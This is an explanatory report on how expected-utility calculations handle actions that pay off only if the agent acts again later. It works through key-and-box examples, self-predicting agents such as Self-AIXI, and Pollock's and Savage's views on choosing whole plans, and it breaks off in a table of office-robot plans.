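# Expected utility when an action pays off only if a later action follows

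## What does the one-step expected-utility formula say?

Expected utility is a number for ranking actions whose results are uncertain. To compute it, an agent lists the results that might follow an action, judges how likely each would be if it took that action and how good each would be, and then averages the goodness, weighting each result by its likelihood. It does the same for every other action open to it and chooses the one with the highest average. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but possibly a company or a robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes expected utility theory as the orthodox account of how one should choose under uncertainty.

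The formula is easy to apply when the agent acts once and then waits. It is harder to apply when a good result also requires the same agent to act again later. For example, a key is worth buying only if the buyer later uses it to open something. There is no agreement on what the buyer should assume about that later use when deciding whether to buy the key.

### Actions, outcomes, utilities and probabilities

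An *action* is something the agent can do at the moment of choosing. An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, described in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock gives the usual requirement that outcomes exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Exactly one outcome will then come about, so the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1.

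The *utility* of an outcome, written U(o), measures how much the agent wants it. We can derive utilities from the agent's preferences among lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, we can find Bangkok's utility by offering the traveller a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then varying the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities affect the traveller's choices. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and the traveller would make the same choices. John von Neumann and Oskar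 Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, there are always utilities for which the ranking by expected utility matches those preferences.

The *conditional probability* P(o|a), read "the probability of o given a", is how likely the agent takes outcome o to be, supposing that it performs action a. Philosophers disagree about what kind of supposition this should be, as Schwarz explains in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. If a gene caused both a taste for cigarettes and cancer, and smoking itself did no harm, smoking would be a sign of cancer but not a cause. Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability, so they would count the link to cancer against smoking. Causal decision theorists would not, because they want a probability that tracks only what the act brings about. The two readings give the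 same numbers for a drug that works by curing people.

Together, these probabilities make up the agent's *world-model*, which is what it expects to happen after each action it could take. In AI research the term usually means a predictive model of the agent's surroundings. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned such a model, and that the model must become more accurate as the agent performs better or takes on more complex goals.

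With these parts in hand, the formula is one line:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o|a) × U(o)

The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability given *a* multiplied by its utility. This report calls this the *one-step formula* because it evaluates a single action. Schwarz calls the same calculation the "state-free method". Older presentations first divide the world into states that do not depend on the action, such as rain and no rain, and assign probabilities to those states. The state-free method needs only the outcomes and their probabilities given each action.

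### Penicillin and an exam

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) applies the formula to about the simplest case possible. Someone's sister has pneumonia. The two actions are giving her penicillin and not giving it, and the two outcomes are that she lives, with utility 1, or dies, with utility 0.

| Action | P(she lives) | P(she dies) | Expected utility |
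|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Do not give it | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 |

Since 0.9 is larger than 0.3, the sibling gives the penicillin. With utilities of 1 and 0, the expected utility is her chance of survival, which makes the case easy to check but obscures how utilities affect the calculation.

In an example from Schwarz, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't study, she has fun, and passing is worth 5 and failing −2. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. Yet not studying is better for either exam result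 held fixed, since 5 is greater than 1 and −2 is greater than −8. Studying has the higher expected utility because it changes how likely each result is, and the formula represents that influence only in the conditional probabilities.

### What lies between the action and the outcome

The table leaves out everything that happens between an injection and a recovery. In his formalism, Yudkowsky writes, "actions lead directly to outcomes with no intervening events". If a thrown rock flies through the air and knocks an apple off a branch, the formula includes only the throw, the apple on the ground, and a probability connecting them. A whole history can also be a single outcome. If the sister recovered and a black hole then swallowed the Earth, the two events together would be one outcome with one utility.

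The formula leaves out what happens between the action and the outcome, which for many purposes does no harm. A doctor can take the 0.9 from a table of past cases without tracing the drug through the bloodstream. But the formula also leaves out the agent's own later actions, which differ from other intervening events because the agent will decide them. Suppose that penicillin cures only as a course of ten daily doses. The action being evaluated is still the first injection, but the 0.9 now depends in part on whether the sibling gives the other nine. The number doesn't show what the sibling assumed about that. The sibling could assume that they will finish the course, or estimate the chance from their record of finishing things, and either way the result would enter the formula as a plain probability.

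Yudkowsky's essay opens with a chain of this kind. Someone wants chocolate from the supermarket, so they need to drive there, which requires getting into the car, which requires the car keys. They put the keys in their pocket, but take them out again when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. The keys had only instrumental value, which is the value a thing has because of what it leads to. They could lead to chocolate only if the same person then took several further actions.

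Textbooks differ in how they limit the formula to one step. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), list three assumptions behind the basic theory: agents know which actions they can carry out, each action has a probability distribution over outcomes, and utilities express the agents' preferences. They then say that a rational agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility "if agents only act for one step".

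In their worked example, a delivery robot has to get to the mail room and might fall down the stairs on the way. It can go the short way, with a 20% chance of an accident, or the long way, with a 1% chance. It can also wear pads, which are heavy but soften a fall. On a utility scale from 0 to 100, the short way with pads has an expected utility of 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83, compared with 80.6 for the short way without pads, 79.2 for the long way without pads, and 74.55 for the long way with pads. So the robot puts on the pads and takes the short way. The example meets the proviso because the robot makes both choices together before it sets off, and after that only chance affects the outcome.

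Poole and Mackworth drop the proviso when they turn to longer tasks in the chapter *Planning with Uncertainty*. They write that the right action now depends on the agent's own later actions. For example, a doctor may order a test that hurts the patient and cures nothing, because of the treatment it will make possible. An expected-utility calculation that leaves out the treatment would count only the pain of the test.

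### A small decision tree

People usually draw such problems as decision trees, which read from left to right. A square marks a point where the agent chooses a branch. A circle marks a point where chance determines the branch, and each branch leaving a circle has a probability. Each path ends with the utility of following it.

A box holds a prize worth 10. The key to the box costs 1 and has no other use. The agent first decides whether to buy the key and later, if it has the key, whether to open the box. In the drawing, [1] and [2] stand for squares. There are no circles because the prize is certain to be in the box.

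```
[1] ─┬─ do not buy the key ───────────────────────────────────  0
     │
     └─ buy the key (−1) ── [2] ─┬─ leave the box shut ─────── −1
                                 │
                                 └─ open the box (+10) ───────  9
```

Each square is a *decision point*, a moment at which the agent must act, together with the history up to that moment. The history matters because an agent at square 2 has already given up the 1 for the key, and nothing it does there will recover it.

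A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent chooses all at once. This tree has three plans: do not buy; buy and leave the box shut; buy and open the box. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every situation the agent might reach. This tree has four policies, because each must specify an action at both squares. For example, "do not buy, but open the box if you ever hold the key" and "do not buy, and leave the box shut if you ever hold the key" are different policies. They lead to the same behaviour as long as the agent sticks to them, but they prescribe different actions at a square the agent does not expect to visit.

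The distinction between plans and policies matters once the agent learns something along the way, though it can seem minor in a tree this small. Poole and Mackworth, in *Sequential Decisions*, give the example of someone who hears a weather forecast before leaving home. "Bring the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy" is a policy. No fixed sequence of actions can replace it, because the right action depends on a forecast the person hasn't heard yet.

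The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that the agent takes into account. At square 1, an agent with a one-step horizon counts only the price of the key, while an agent with a two-step horizon also counts the box. *Agent Design Space*, from the same textbook, uses the example of a dog. When its owner calls, the dog turns round and runs for a reward at the end of the run, so it looks at least a little way ahead. It probably does nothing for a reward months away, whereas people work hard now to get a holiday next year.

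To score "buy the key" at square 1 with the one-step formula, the agent needs the probabilities of ending up with 9 and with −1, given that it buys. The tree does not include them, because only circles have probabilities and the branches to 9 and −1 split at a square. Poole and Mackworth note that, in general, a decision variable has no probability distribution, because the agent chooses its value. But the formula still requires these probabilities. If they are to come from the agent's world-model, the model must include a *self-prediction*, a part that gives probabilities for the agent's own later choices.

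When the outcome of an action also depends on what the agent does next, the agent could fill the gap in the formula in three ways. It could assume that it will choose well at square 2. This is the idea behind backward induction, which settles the last choice first and uses its value to settle the one before. It could instead forecast what it will actually do, weaknesses included. Or it could compare whole plans or policies instead of scoring single actions; Yudkowsky notes in passing that an "action" in his formula can stand for a whole sequence. These approaches can lead to different choices about the same key.

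Writers also disagree about whether the gap shows that the formula is wrong or only incomplete. Pollock thinks it is wrong because it has agents evaluate and choose actions one at a time, when they ought to choose plans. An action may be worth doing only because it belongs to a good plan. An earlier version of his argument, *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (2003), says, "If plan-based decision theory is true, classical decision theory must be false." Yet Pollock also grants there that classical theory is "mute" on whether an agent could perform more than one of the actions on its list, and that single actions may have no well-defined expected value outside their context. Those concessions fit better with the rival view that the formula is incomplete. On that view, the sum is correct for whatever probabilities one puts into it, but the formula needs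 to be supplemented with an account of where the agent's probabilities for its own later choices should come from.

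## How does the formula value a first action that needs a second one?

In the small tree, the only alternative to buying the key was doing nothing. A fuller version adds a better alternative and more ways to waste the key. At step 1 the agent either takes a coin worth 2 or pays 1 for the key. At step 2 it has five moves: try the lid of the box, read a newspaper, take a nap, water a plant, or walk out of the room. If the agent has the key, trying the lid opens the box and yields 10. Without the key, the lid stays shut. The other four moves are worth nothing with or without the key. The game ends after step 2.

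| First action | Second action | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | Any of the five | 2 |
| Buy the key | Open the box | −1 + 10 = 9 |
| Buy the key | Any of the other four | −1 |

The table shows that the best pair of actions is to buy the key and open the box. But the one-step formula ranks single actions, so it requires one number for "buy the key", and two of the three rows begin with that action.

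### Expanding over the second action

Probability theory has a rule for this situation. The agent will make exactly one of the five moves at step 2. So the probability of an outcome after a first action a₁ is the probability that the outcome comes about by way of the first move, plus the probability that it comes about by way of the second, and so on through all five. Each of these is the probability of the move multiplied by the probability of the outcome given both actions:

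P(o|a₁) = Σₐ₂ P(a₂|a₁) × P(o|a₁, a₂)

The factor P(o|a₁, a₂) describes the world, including whether the key fits and whether the prize is there. The factor P(a₂|a₁) is the self-prediction.

Let q be the probability that the agent opens the box once it has the key. Opening leads to 9 for certain, and each of the other moves leads to −1 for certain, so P(9|key) = q and P(−1|key) = 1 − q. The formula then gives

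EU(key) = 9 × q + (−1) × (1 − q) = 10q − 1.

To value the coin, the agent doesn't need to predict its own move, because all five moves leave it with 2. Buying the key therefore has the higher expected utility when 10q − 1 > 2, that is, when q > 0.3.

If the key costs c, the prize is worth b and the alternative is worth v, taking the key has the higher expected utility when q exceeds (v + c)/b. In the small tree, where the alternative was worth 0, this threshold was 0.1. With a prize of 100 instead of 10, even an agent that opens the box only one time in twenty should give up the coin for the key.

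The same expansion appears in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from rewards. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues write it in two alternating steps. The value of a situation is the average value of the actions available there, weighted by the probability that the agent's policy chooses each one. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the new situation, averaged over what might happen next, where γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. Holding the key is then worth 10q, and buying it is worth −1 + γ × 10q. With γ at 1, this is the sum above. With γ at 0.9, the threshold for q rises from 0.3 to a third, because γ shrinks the later reward from the box but not the immediate reward from the coin.

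### Where the number for q could come from

The expansion works with any q between 0 and 1. Four ways of choosing it give four different values for the same key.

| Assumption about step 2 | q | EU(key) | Higher-ranked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world stops after step 1 | 0 | −1 | Coin |
| The later self moves at random | 0.2 | 1 | Coin |
| The later self repeats a record of 4 openings in 10 | 0.4 | 3 | Key |
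| The later self is competent, and the agent knows it | 1 | 9 | Key |

An agent with a one-step horizon arrives at the first row. The one-step formula doesn't force this horizon on the agent, because an agent can evaluate one action at a time and still count later rewards. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) define an agent that does this by adding everything it expects to receive afterwards to the immediate reward, with a "self-model" supplying its later actions. They distinguish this from planning with a horizon of 1, which gives −1 for the key, while their agent gets 10q − 1.

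The second row depends on how finely we divide up the moves, so it is not the neutral choice it seems to be for someone who knows nothing about the later self. Changing the list of moves changes the key's value even when the box, the key and the agent stay the same. If we remove napping and watering the plant from the list, q rises to a third and the key is worth 2.33, more than the coin. If we instead split "walk out" into leaving by the left door and leaving by the right, there are six moves and the key is worth only 0.67.

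A complete description of the box and the key wouldn't settle the matter either. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows how to turn a model of the environment into a model of whole histories. The environment model gives the probability of each observation after each action, but it contains no probabilities for the actions themselves, so Wyeth and Hutter have to add them. They give every action the same probability and say that any other distribution would also work.

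Past behaviour is a better guide, and Catt and colleagues describe an agent that uses it. The agent, Self-AIXI, is a variant of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that plans by searching through all possible futures. Self-AIXI searches much less. It keeps a list of hypotheses about its own policy and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of its actions. It evaluates each available action by assuming it will then behave as those hypotheses predict.

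Suppose such an agent assigns probability 0.5 to each of two hypotheses about itself. Either it is an opener, which opens the box nine times in ten when it has the key, or it is an idler, which opens it one time in ten. At first q is 0.5 and the key is worth 4, so the agent buys it. If it then opens the box, the probability that it is an opener rises to 0.9, q rises to 0.82, and the next key is worth 7.2. If it leaves the box shut, q falls to 0.18 and the next key is worth 0.8, which is less than the coin.

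Once Self-AIXI has the key, it should normally see itself open the box, because it only has to compare 10 with 0 and doesn't need to predict its later actions. Opening the box improves its record, which raises the value it assigns to taking the key at step 1. Catt and colleagues compared approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

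Recent AI agents also differ in whose later behaviour they assume. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent called WMA, which predicts what it would see after each candidate action, rates each prediction with a value model, and takes the highest-rated action. One version of the value model learned from recorded web tasks, where each step's label was its position divided by the total number of steps. Buying the key, the first of two steps, scores 0.5 on that scale, even for an agent that would never open the box. Another system, WM-PPO, learns its values from the returns of its current policy, so its ratings reflect what that agent tends to do next.

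For the last row of the table, the agent can solve the step 2 problem in advance. Opening the box will be worth 10 and everything else 0, so an agent that chooses well will open it. Setting q to 1 is therefore a forecast, and it is correct only if the agent will be competent at step 2. If the agent is so distractible that it opens the box one time in five, the correct q is 0.2, and the coin is the better first action for that agent, even though a more reliable one should buy the key. The step-by-step formulas address whether the agent should simply assume the best second action instead of forecasting what it will do.

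### Why the agent's own choices belong in the forecast

Suppose the box stands outdoors and frost jams the lock one day in five. If the agent has the key, it tries the lid nine times in ten, whatever the weather. The chance of getting the prize after buying the key is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the key is worth 6.2. An agent that ignored the frost would value the key at 8, and one that ignored its own lapses would value it at 7. Both would be overestimates because each leaves out something that can keep the box shut. The key would still be worth 6.2 if the lock worked nine times in ten and the agent remembered to try the lid four times in five.

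So to give the probability of the prize, the world-model has to cover the agent's later behaviour as well as the weather. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses a model of this kind, which "includes beliefs about the agent's own future actions". The paper contrasts it with the usual model in AI, where the agent stands outside its environment and affects it only through its moves. The usual model suits a chess program much better than a robot that has to inspect and repair itself, because the robot has to predict its own workings too.

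Their model calculates the probability of a whole history by multiplying, in order, the probability of the agent's hidden state and the probabilities of the alternating actions and observations that follow. The hidden state contains facts about the agent that it can't inspect, such as whether it has a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. For the key, the factors would be the probabilities of the hidden state, of buying the key given that state, of whatever the agent sees next, of opening the box given everything so far, and of finding the prize.

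Hidden facts of this sort can make q depend on how one reads "given that the agent buys the key". Suppose half of all agents are tidy and half are scatterbrained. Tidy agents buy the key 80% of the time and, having bought it, open the box 40% of the time. Scatterbrained agents buy it 20% of the time and, having bought it, open the box 5% of the time. An evidential decision theorist treats the purchase as evidence of tidiness, which raises the probability that the agent is tidy from 0.5 to 0.8. That makes q 0.33 and the key worth 2.3, slightly more than the coin. A causal decision theorist leaves the probability at 0.5, because buying the key does not make an agent tidier. Then q is 0.225 and the key is worth 1.25, less than the coin. The expansion over second actions is valid on both readings, since each starts from a proper probability distribution. Everitt and colleagues go on to define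 decision rules in which the agent takes its later actions from the policy it is evaluating and uses the action probabilities only to learn about the hidden state. They attribute the disagreement between the causal rule and the closest evidential rule to the belief about the hidden state, which is also the source of the disagreement in this example.

They also require that the model give every available action a probability above zero. If an agent were certain it would take the coin, probabilities conditional on buying the key would be undefined, so there would be no q to put into the formula. Meulemans and colleagues impose a similar condition, and note that an agent can meet it by including among its hypotheses one in which everything happens at random. Beyond this, the agent needs no view on how likely it is to buy the key, because the formula conditions on the purchase.

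Opening the box is up to the agent, unlike the weather, but at step 1 the agent still has to predict whether it will do so. It can't open the box yet, and the most it can do is resolve to open it later. The resolution may well raise q, and an agent that keeps 95% of its resolutions can use 0.95. It can't use 1, because people often decide to do something and never get round to it. *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (Pollock 2002) gives the example of an afternoon's trip to the grocery store. Whether an agent can coherently assign probabilities to choices it hasn't made yet is a separate difficulty.

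The same requirement comes up in work on robots and organisms. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that a world-model for an agent with a body must represent that agent as part of the world. The model has to include whether the agent's sensors and actuators still work and how reliable its current policy is, because these determine which plans the agent can carry out.

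Putting actions and observations into one model can make learning harder, though. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that models its own actions the same way it models everything else it observes. They prove that it can fail in a very simple environment where the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. For certain sequences of actions, the model never reliably assigns this pattern a high probability. This suggests that, in the key example, erratic behaviour by the agent could spoil its predictions about the lock as well as about itself. However, the proof assumes an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that the model can learn any deterministic environment if its probabilities are first rescaled to add up to 1.

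### Forecasts that experience does not correct

People who wrongly predict their own later choice may never discover the error, because the prediction helps determine whether they face that choice at all. If they wrongly predict the weather, they soon see what the weather actually is.

Suppose two agents play the key-and-box game every day. Each estimates q as the share of its past keys that it used to open the box, starting from an imagined record of ten keys. The pessimist's imagined record has one opening, but it would always open the box if it had the key. The optimist's has nine, but it always gets distracted before opening the box.

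On the first day the optimist values the key at 8, buys it, and ends up with −1, which is 3 less than the coin would have given it. It records this failure and each one that follows. After twenty days the record shows nine openings in thirty, so q is down to 0.3 and the optimist no longer values the key above the coin. By then it has spent 20 on keys and passed up coins worth 40. After one more failure, it would stop buying keys for good.

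The pessimist values the key at 0 and takes the coin. It reaches step 2 without a key, so nothing it does there shows what it would have done with one. On the thousandth day, its record is still one opening for every ten keys. It has gained 7 less a day than it would have by buying the key and opening the box, yet every prediction it has been able to check has come true. Three purchases would have been enough to change its mind, since four openings in thirteen is just over 0.3.

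This error is self-confirming only in that the forecast prevents the observation that would show it to be false. The pessimist would still open the box if someone handed it the key. An agent can also fall into this state from a reasonable starting point. The agent with the opener and idler hypotheses began at 0.5, and a single lapse took it to 0.18, below the threshold, where it would stop buying keys and stop learning about itself.

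More coins would not help, even if the agent used the evidence perfectly. The agent would take the coin every day under either the policy "take the coin, but open the box if you ever hold the key" or the policy "take the coin, and leave the box shut if you ever hold the key". Bayes' rule shifts probability between hypotheses only when they give different probabilities to what the agent observes, so if the pessimist starts out nine times as confident in the second policy as in the first, it stays nine times as confident.

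The convergence theorems for self-predicting agents don't rule this out. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions about itself and its surroundings approach the truth if it gives the truth some weight from the start. But the guarantee covers only the history that actually unfolds, so an agent that always takes the coin can predict coins perfectly and still be badly wrong about keys. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI under an extra assumption, that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that the agent's shortfall from the best possible result can't be too much larger after actions it doesn't take than after actions it does. They conjecture that the assumption holds outside some exotic cases. It has to exclude agents like the pessimist, because the pessimist's losses never shrink.

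The pessimist could escape the trap by counting the value of what it would learn from buying the key. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.1 to being an agent that always opens the box and 0.9 to being one that never does. Buying the key once has an expected value 2 lower than taking the coin. But with probability 0.1 the agent will discover that it opens boxes, and will then gain 7 on each remaining day. Over three further days, the expected gain is 0.1 × 7 × 3 = 2.1, which exceeds the initial expected loss. The trap therefore catches agents that score each day separately or have too few days left to make up that loss. This calculation still relies on a self-prediction, since it assumes that the agent will keep buying keys once it learns that it uses them.

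### Which part of the calculation is at fault

The pessimist mistakenly takes the coin because P(a₂|a₁) is wrong. The utilities are right, and so are the probabilities of each outcome given both actions, because the key fits and the prize is in the box. The expansion is a theorem of probability, so it holds for every agent whose probabilities are consistent. If we replace the pessimist's 0.1 with the correct 1 and change nothing else, the formula gives the key a value of 9, which is exactly what the pessimist would get by buying it.

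An agent can't avoid the problem by declining to predict its own later action, because the formula requires P(9|key), which here is q. If the agent treats the world as stopping after step 1, the formula gives the same value as if the agent had predicted that it would leave the box shut.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the car keys lose their instrumental value when an earthquake destroys the chocolate. The key to the box can lose its value even if nothing outside the agent changes. With the same lock, prize and utilities, it is worth 9 when q is 1 and −1 when q is 0.

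The formula correctly values buying the key at only 1 on average for the distractible agent, whose correct q is 0.2. The agent therefore takes the coin and gets 2, although it could have had 9 by buying the key and opening the box. It misses the 9 because it would not reliably follow the formula at step 2. Opening the box is worth 10 at that step and the other moves are worth nothing, so the formula selects opening it, but the agent would do so only one time in five.

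## Can a whole plan be treated as one action?

The agent needs a prediction of its own next move only because the one-step formula scores the first move by itself. The oldest repair scores all the moves together. Nothing in the sum requires *a* to be a single act, so we can put a whole policy in its place:

EU(π) = Σₒ P(o|π) × U(o)

π (pi) stands for a policy, and P(o|π) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does what the policy prescribes at every decision point it reaches. The agent carries out the policy with the highest score. In the key-and-box example, the policy of buying the key and then opening the box scores 9. The calculation contains no q because the policy already specifies the second move.

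### Look before you leap

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated a whole plan as one action when they analyzed games in the 1940s. A game of chess takes dozens of moves, but they described it as if each player made a single choice before play began, picking a *strategy*, or policy for the whole game. Savage (1972, first published in 1954) did the same in *Foundations of Statistics* for one person facing an uncertain world.

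In Savage's omelet example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. Breaking the egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and five wasted eggs and no omelet if it is rotten.

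If the omelet is ruined, the person must decide what else to have for breakfast. Savage answers that the original list of acts should already include that choice. It should replace the single act of breaking the egg into the bowl with several, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" and another that ends in a restaurant. The person then makes one decision that covers every contingency, instead of a chain of decisions, and the theory no longer involves time.

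Savage sums up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasts it with crossing a bridge when one comes to it. He also gives an example from statistics, his own field. An experiment, like the key, pays off only through what someone later does with it. Many experimenters collect data first and ask a statistician afterwards what conclusions to draw, but statisticians consider it good practice to plan the experiment and its analysis together.

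### How fast the list grows

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of three steps, and sees either a red or a green light between steps. It has one decision point at step 1, two at step 2 (one for each light) and four at step 3, for a total of seven. A policy specifies one of the two actions at each decision point, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies.

| Steps | Decision points | Fixed sequences of actions | Policies |
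|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 2¹⁰²³, about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

A problem with m actions, k possible observations (k greater than 1) and T steps has (kᵀ − 1)/(k − 1) decision points, and the number of policies is m raised to the number of decision points. A computer that scored a trillion policies a second would need about 3 × 10²⁸⁸ years to score all those in the last row. Most of the growth comes from the observations, since an agent that ignored the lights would have only 1,024 action sequences to compare.

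This count distinguishes decision points only by what the agent has seen. If the history also includes the agent's own earlier moves, three steps contain 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 decision points and allow about 2.1 million policies. Many of those policies differ only in what they prescribe after moves they rule out.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* objects that listing every sequence is like listing all the sentences one could type in 100 letters. It also points out that a human planner who sees that "shoot my own foot off" is a bad first act will reject all the sequences that begin with it at once. In the ten-step problem, rejecting one first action eliminates 512 sequences. But if each sequence is a single undivided action, the agent's representation doesn't record that those 512 begin the same way, so the agent must score them one at a time.

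An agent must use this shortcut carefully, because buying a key also looks bad on its own. It can safely discard every plan that begins with a given step only if even the best of those plans would leave it worse off than some option it already has. This condition plausibly holds for the foot but not for the key. Checking it requires estimating what could follow, though a rough upper limit is often enough. Working backwards from the last step saves far more work, and it also depends on keeping the steps separate.

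So far, the only problem is the amount of computation. An agent with unlimited time could score all 2¹⁰²³ policies, and we have no reason yet to think it would choose the wrong one.

### Actions that interfere and actions that cooperate

*Are Plans Necessary?* (McDermott 2008) contrasts two views of an agent's options at a given time. On the classical view, the options are the acts the agent could perform then. On the alternative, they are in general courses of action that extend into the future. Savage moved from acts to policies as if he were only filling in detail. Pollock relies on two examples to argue that the two views conflict.

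In the first example, a delivery robot is deciding whether to deliver a package before or after recharging, and which recharging station to use. Recharging first looks better because the battery is low, and the station across town looks better because it is cheaper. But the robot has other errands there that would take up the afternoon, so if it recharges there first, the package will be late.

Pollock gives no figures, so suppose that recharging first is worth 4 because it removes the risk of a flat battery. Suppose also that using the cheap station saves 3, and that doing both makes the delivery late, which subtracts 5.

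| | Near station | Cheap station |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver first | 0 | 3 |
| Recharge first | 4 | 2 |

If the robot considers each question separately and treats the answer to the other as a coin toss, recharging first is worth 3 on average, against 1.5 for delivering first. The cheap station is worth 2.5 and the near one 2. The robot therefore recharges first at the cheap station and gets 2, the second-worst result in the table. Recharging first at the near station would have given it 4. The method fails because the value of each station depends on whether the robot recharges first.

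The second example concerns actions that help one another. An agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a truck that can safely carry one ton. Both loads would fit, at some risk to the springs. Pollock lists three actions, which are to take the gold, take the silver, or take both on one trip. Suppose that each delivery is worth 10, a trip costs 1, and overloading the truck has a 20% chance of doing damage worth 15. Taking the gold alone is then worth 9, the silver alone 9, and both together 20 − 1 − 3 = 16. Under the formula, the agent should take both on one trip, even though two separate trips would be worth 18 if there is time for them.

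This is why Pollock thinks agents should choose plans. Carrying the gold alone is worse than overloading the truck when the two are compared directly, but it is still the right thing to do because it is half of the better plan. He expects researchers in AI planning to find this obvious, since their programs compare plans. But he objects that they justify choosing plans by appealing to classical decision theory, which contradicts it.

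### Was the list of alternatives wrong?

A defender of the formula can reply that it was applied to the wrong list. The agent can bring about the outcome worth 18, but no item on the list leads to it.

The omission is easy to see in the longer version of Pollock's argument. He defines each action on the list as doing that one thing and none of the others, so that its value doesn't include the chance that the agent will also perform another. "Take the gold on a trip" then means taking the gold and leaving the silver behind. Defined this way, the three actions exclude one another but do not cover everything the agent could do.

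Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, proposes conditions that a list of options should meet. His *Cover* condition requires that if the agent can make something true by a decision it could take now, some option on the list would bring it about. If deciding on two trips would result in two trips, Pollock's list fails this condition. Another condition, *Maximality*, excludes an option if another option entails it. Once "take the gold, then the silver" is on the list, "take the gold" must be removed. Schwarz says that he cannot prove these conditions and claims only that they are intuitively appealing and fit together well. Still, they explain what is odd about the truck example, and the formula can be kept.

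But this reply concedes a good deal to Pollock, since the option it adds is a plan. It also works only if the decision would produce both trips. Schwarz shows the danger of assuming so with the example of someone who is thinking of eating a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. If we describe the option as "eat a blueberry", the calculation leaves out the chance of poisoning, because nobody is poisoned in the cases where that description is true. Schwarz argues that an option should contain no information of which the agent is unsure. By the same reasoning, an agent that often abandons jobs halfway should not list "make two trips" as an option, because that description assumes the agent will make the second trip.

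Such an agent can still apply the formula to the first trip alone. If r is the probability that it will go back for the silver, carrying the gold is worth 9 + 9r, which exceeds 16 when r is above 7/9, or about 0.78. Similarly, if the robot predicts that it will choose the better order once it has picked a station, the near station is worth 4 and the cheap one 3, so it picks the near one.

Both examples therefore work against a formula that scores each action as though the agent would do nothing else important, or would choose its other actions at random. They are much weaker against a formula whose probabilities include what the agent will do next. Pollock could fairly answer that r is high mainly because the agent has decided to make two trips, and that deciding this is adopting a plan. The prediction used to justify the single action may then itself depend on a plan.

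### A rival with a useful errand added

Pollock also rejects the rule of picking the plan with the highest expected value, though it is the obvious rule if agents choose between plans. This rejection is the more unusual part of his argument.

An agent has to choose between two plans only if they compete. Sometimes carrying out one makes the other impossible, which Pollock calls *strong competition*. Often the agent could do both but has no reason to. For example, an office robot has to copy a document and take it to either of two offices, and a second copy would add no value. If a delivered copy is worth 10 and the trips to offices 1 and 2 reduce that value by 2 and 3, the plans are worth 8 and 7, while doing both is worth only 5. Pollock says that two plans *compete weakly* when merging them gives a plan worth less than at least one of them alone.

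Weak competition does not sort plans into separate sets of alternatives. Suppose a bride wants something borrowed and something blue, and only one of each. Item x is borrowed, z is blue, and y is both. Choosing x competes with choosing y, and choosing y competes with choosing z, but she can choose x and z together. So the rule has to be that the agent adopts a plan only if no weak competitor has a higher expected value, rather than that the agent picks the best plan from a set.

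Now give the robot another useful thing to do, such as recharging its battery, worth 4, or emptying a mail tray, worth 3.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Office 1 | 8 |
| Office 2, then recharge | 11 |
| Office 1, then recharge | 12 |
| Office 2, then recharge and empty the tray | 14 |
| Office 1, then recharge and empty the tray | 15 |

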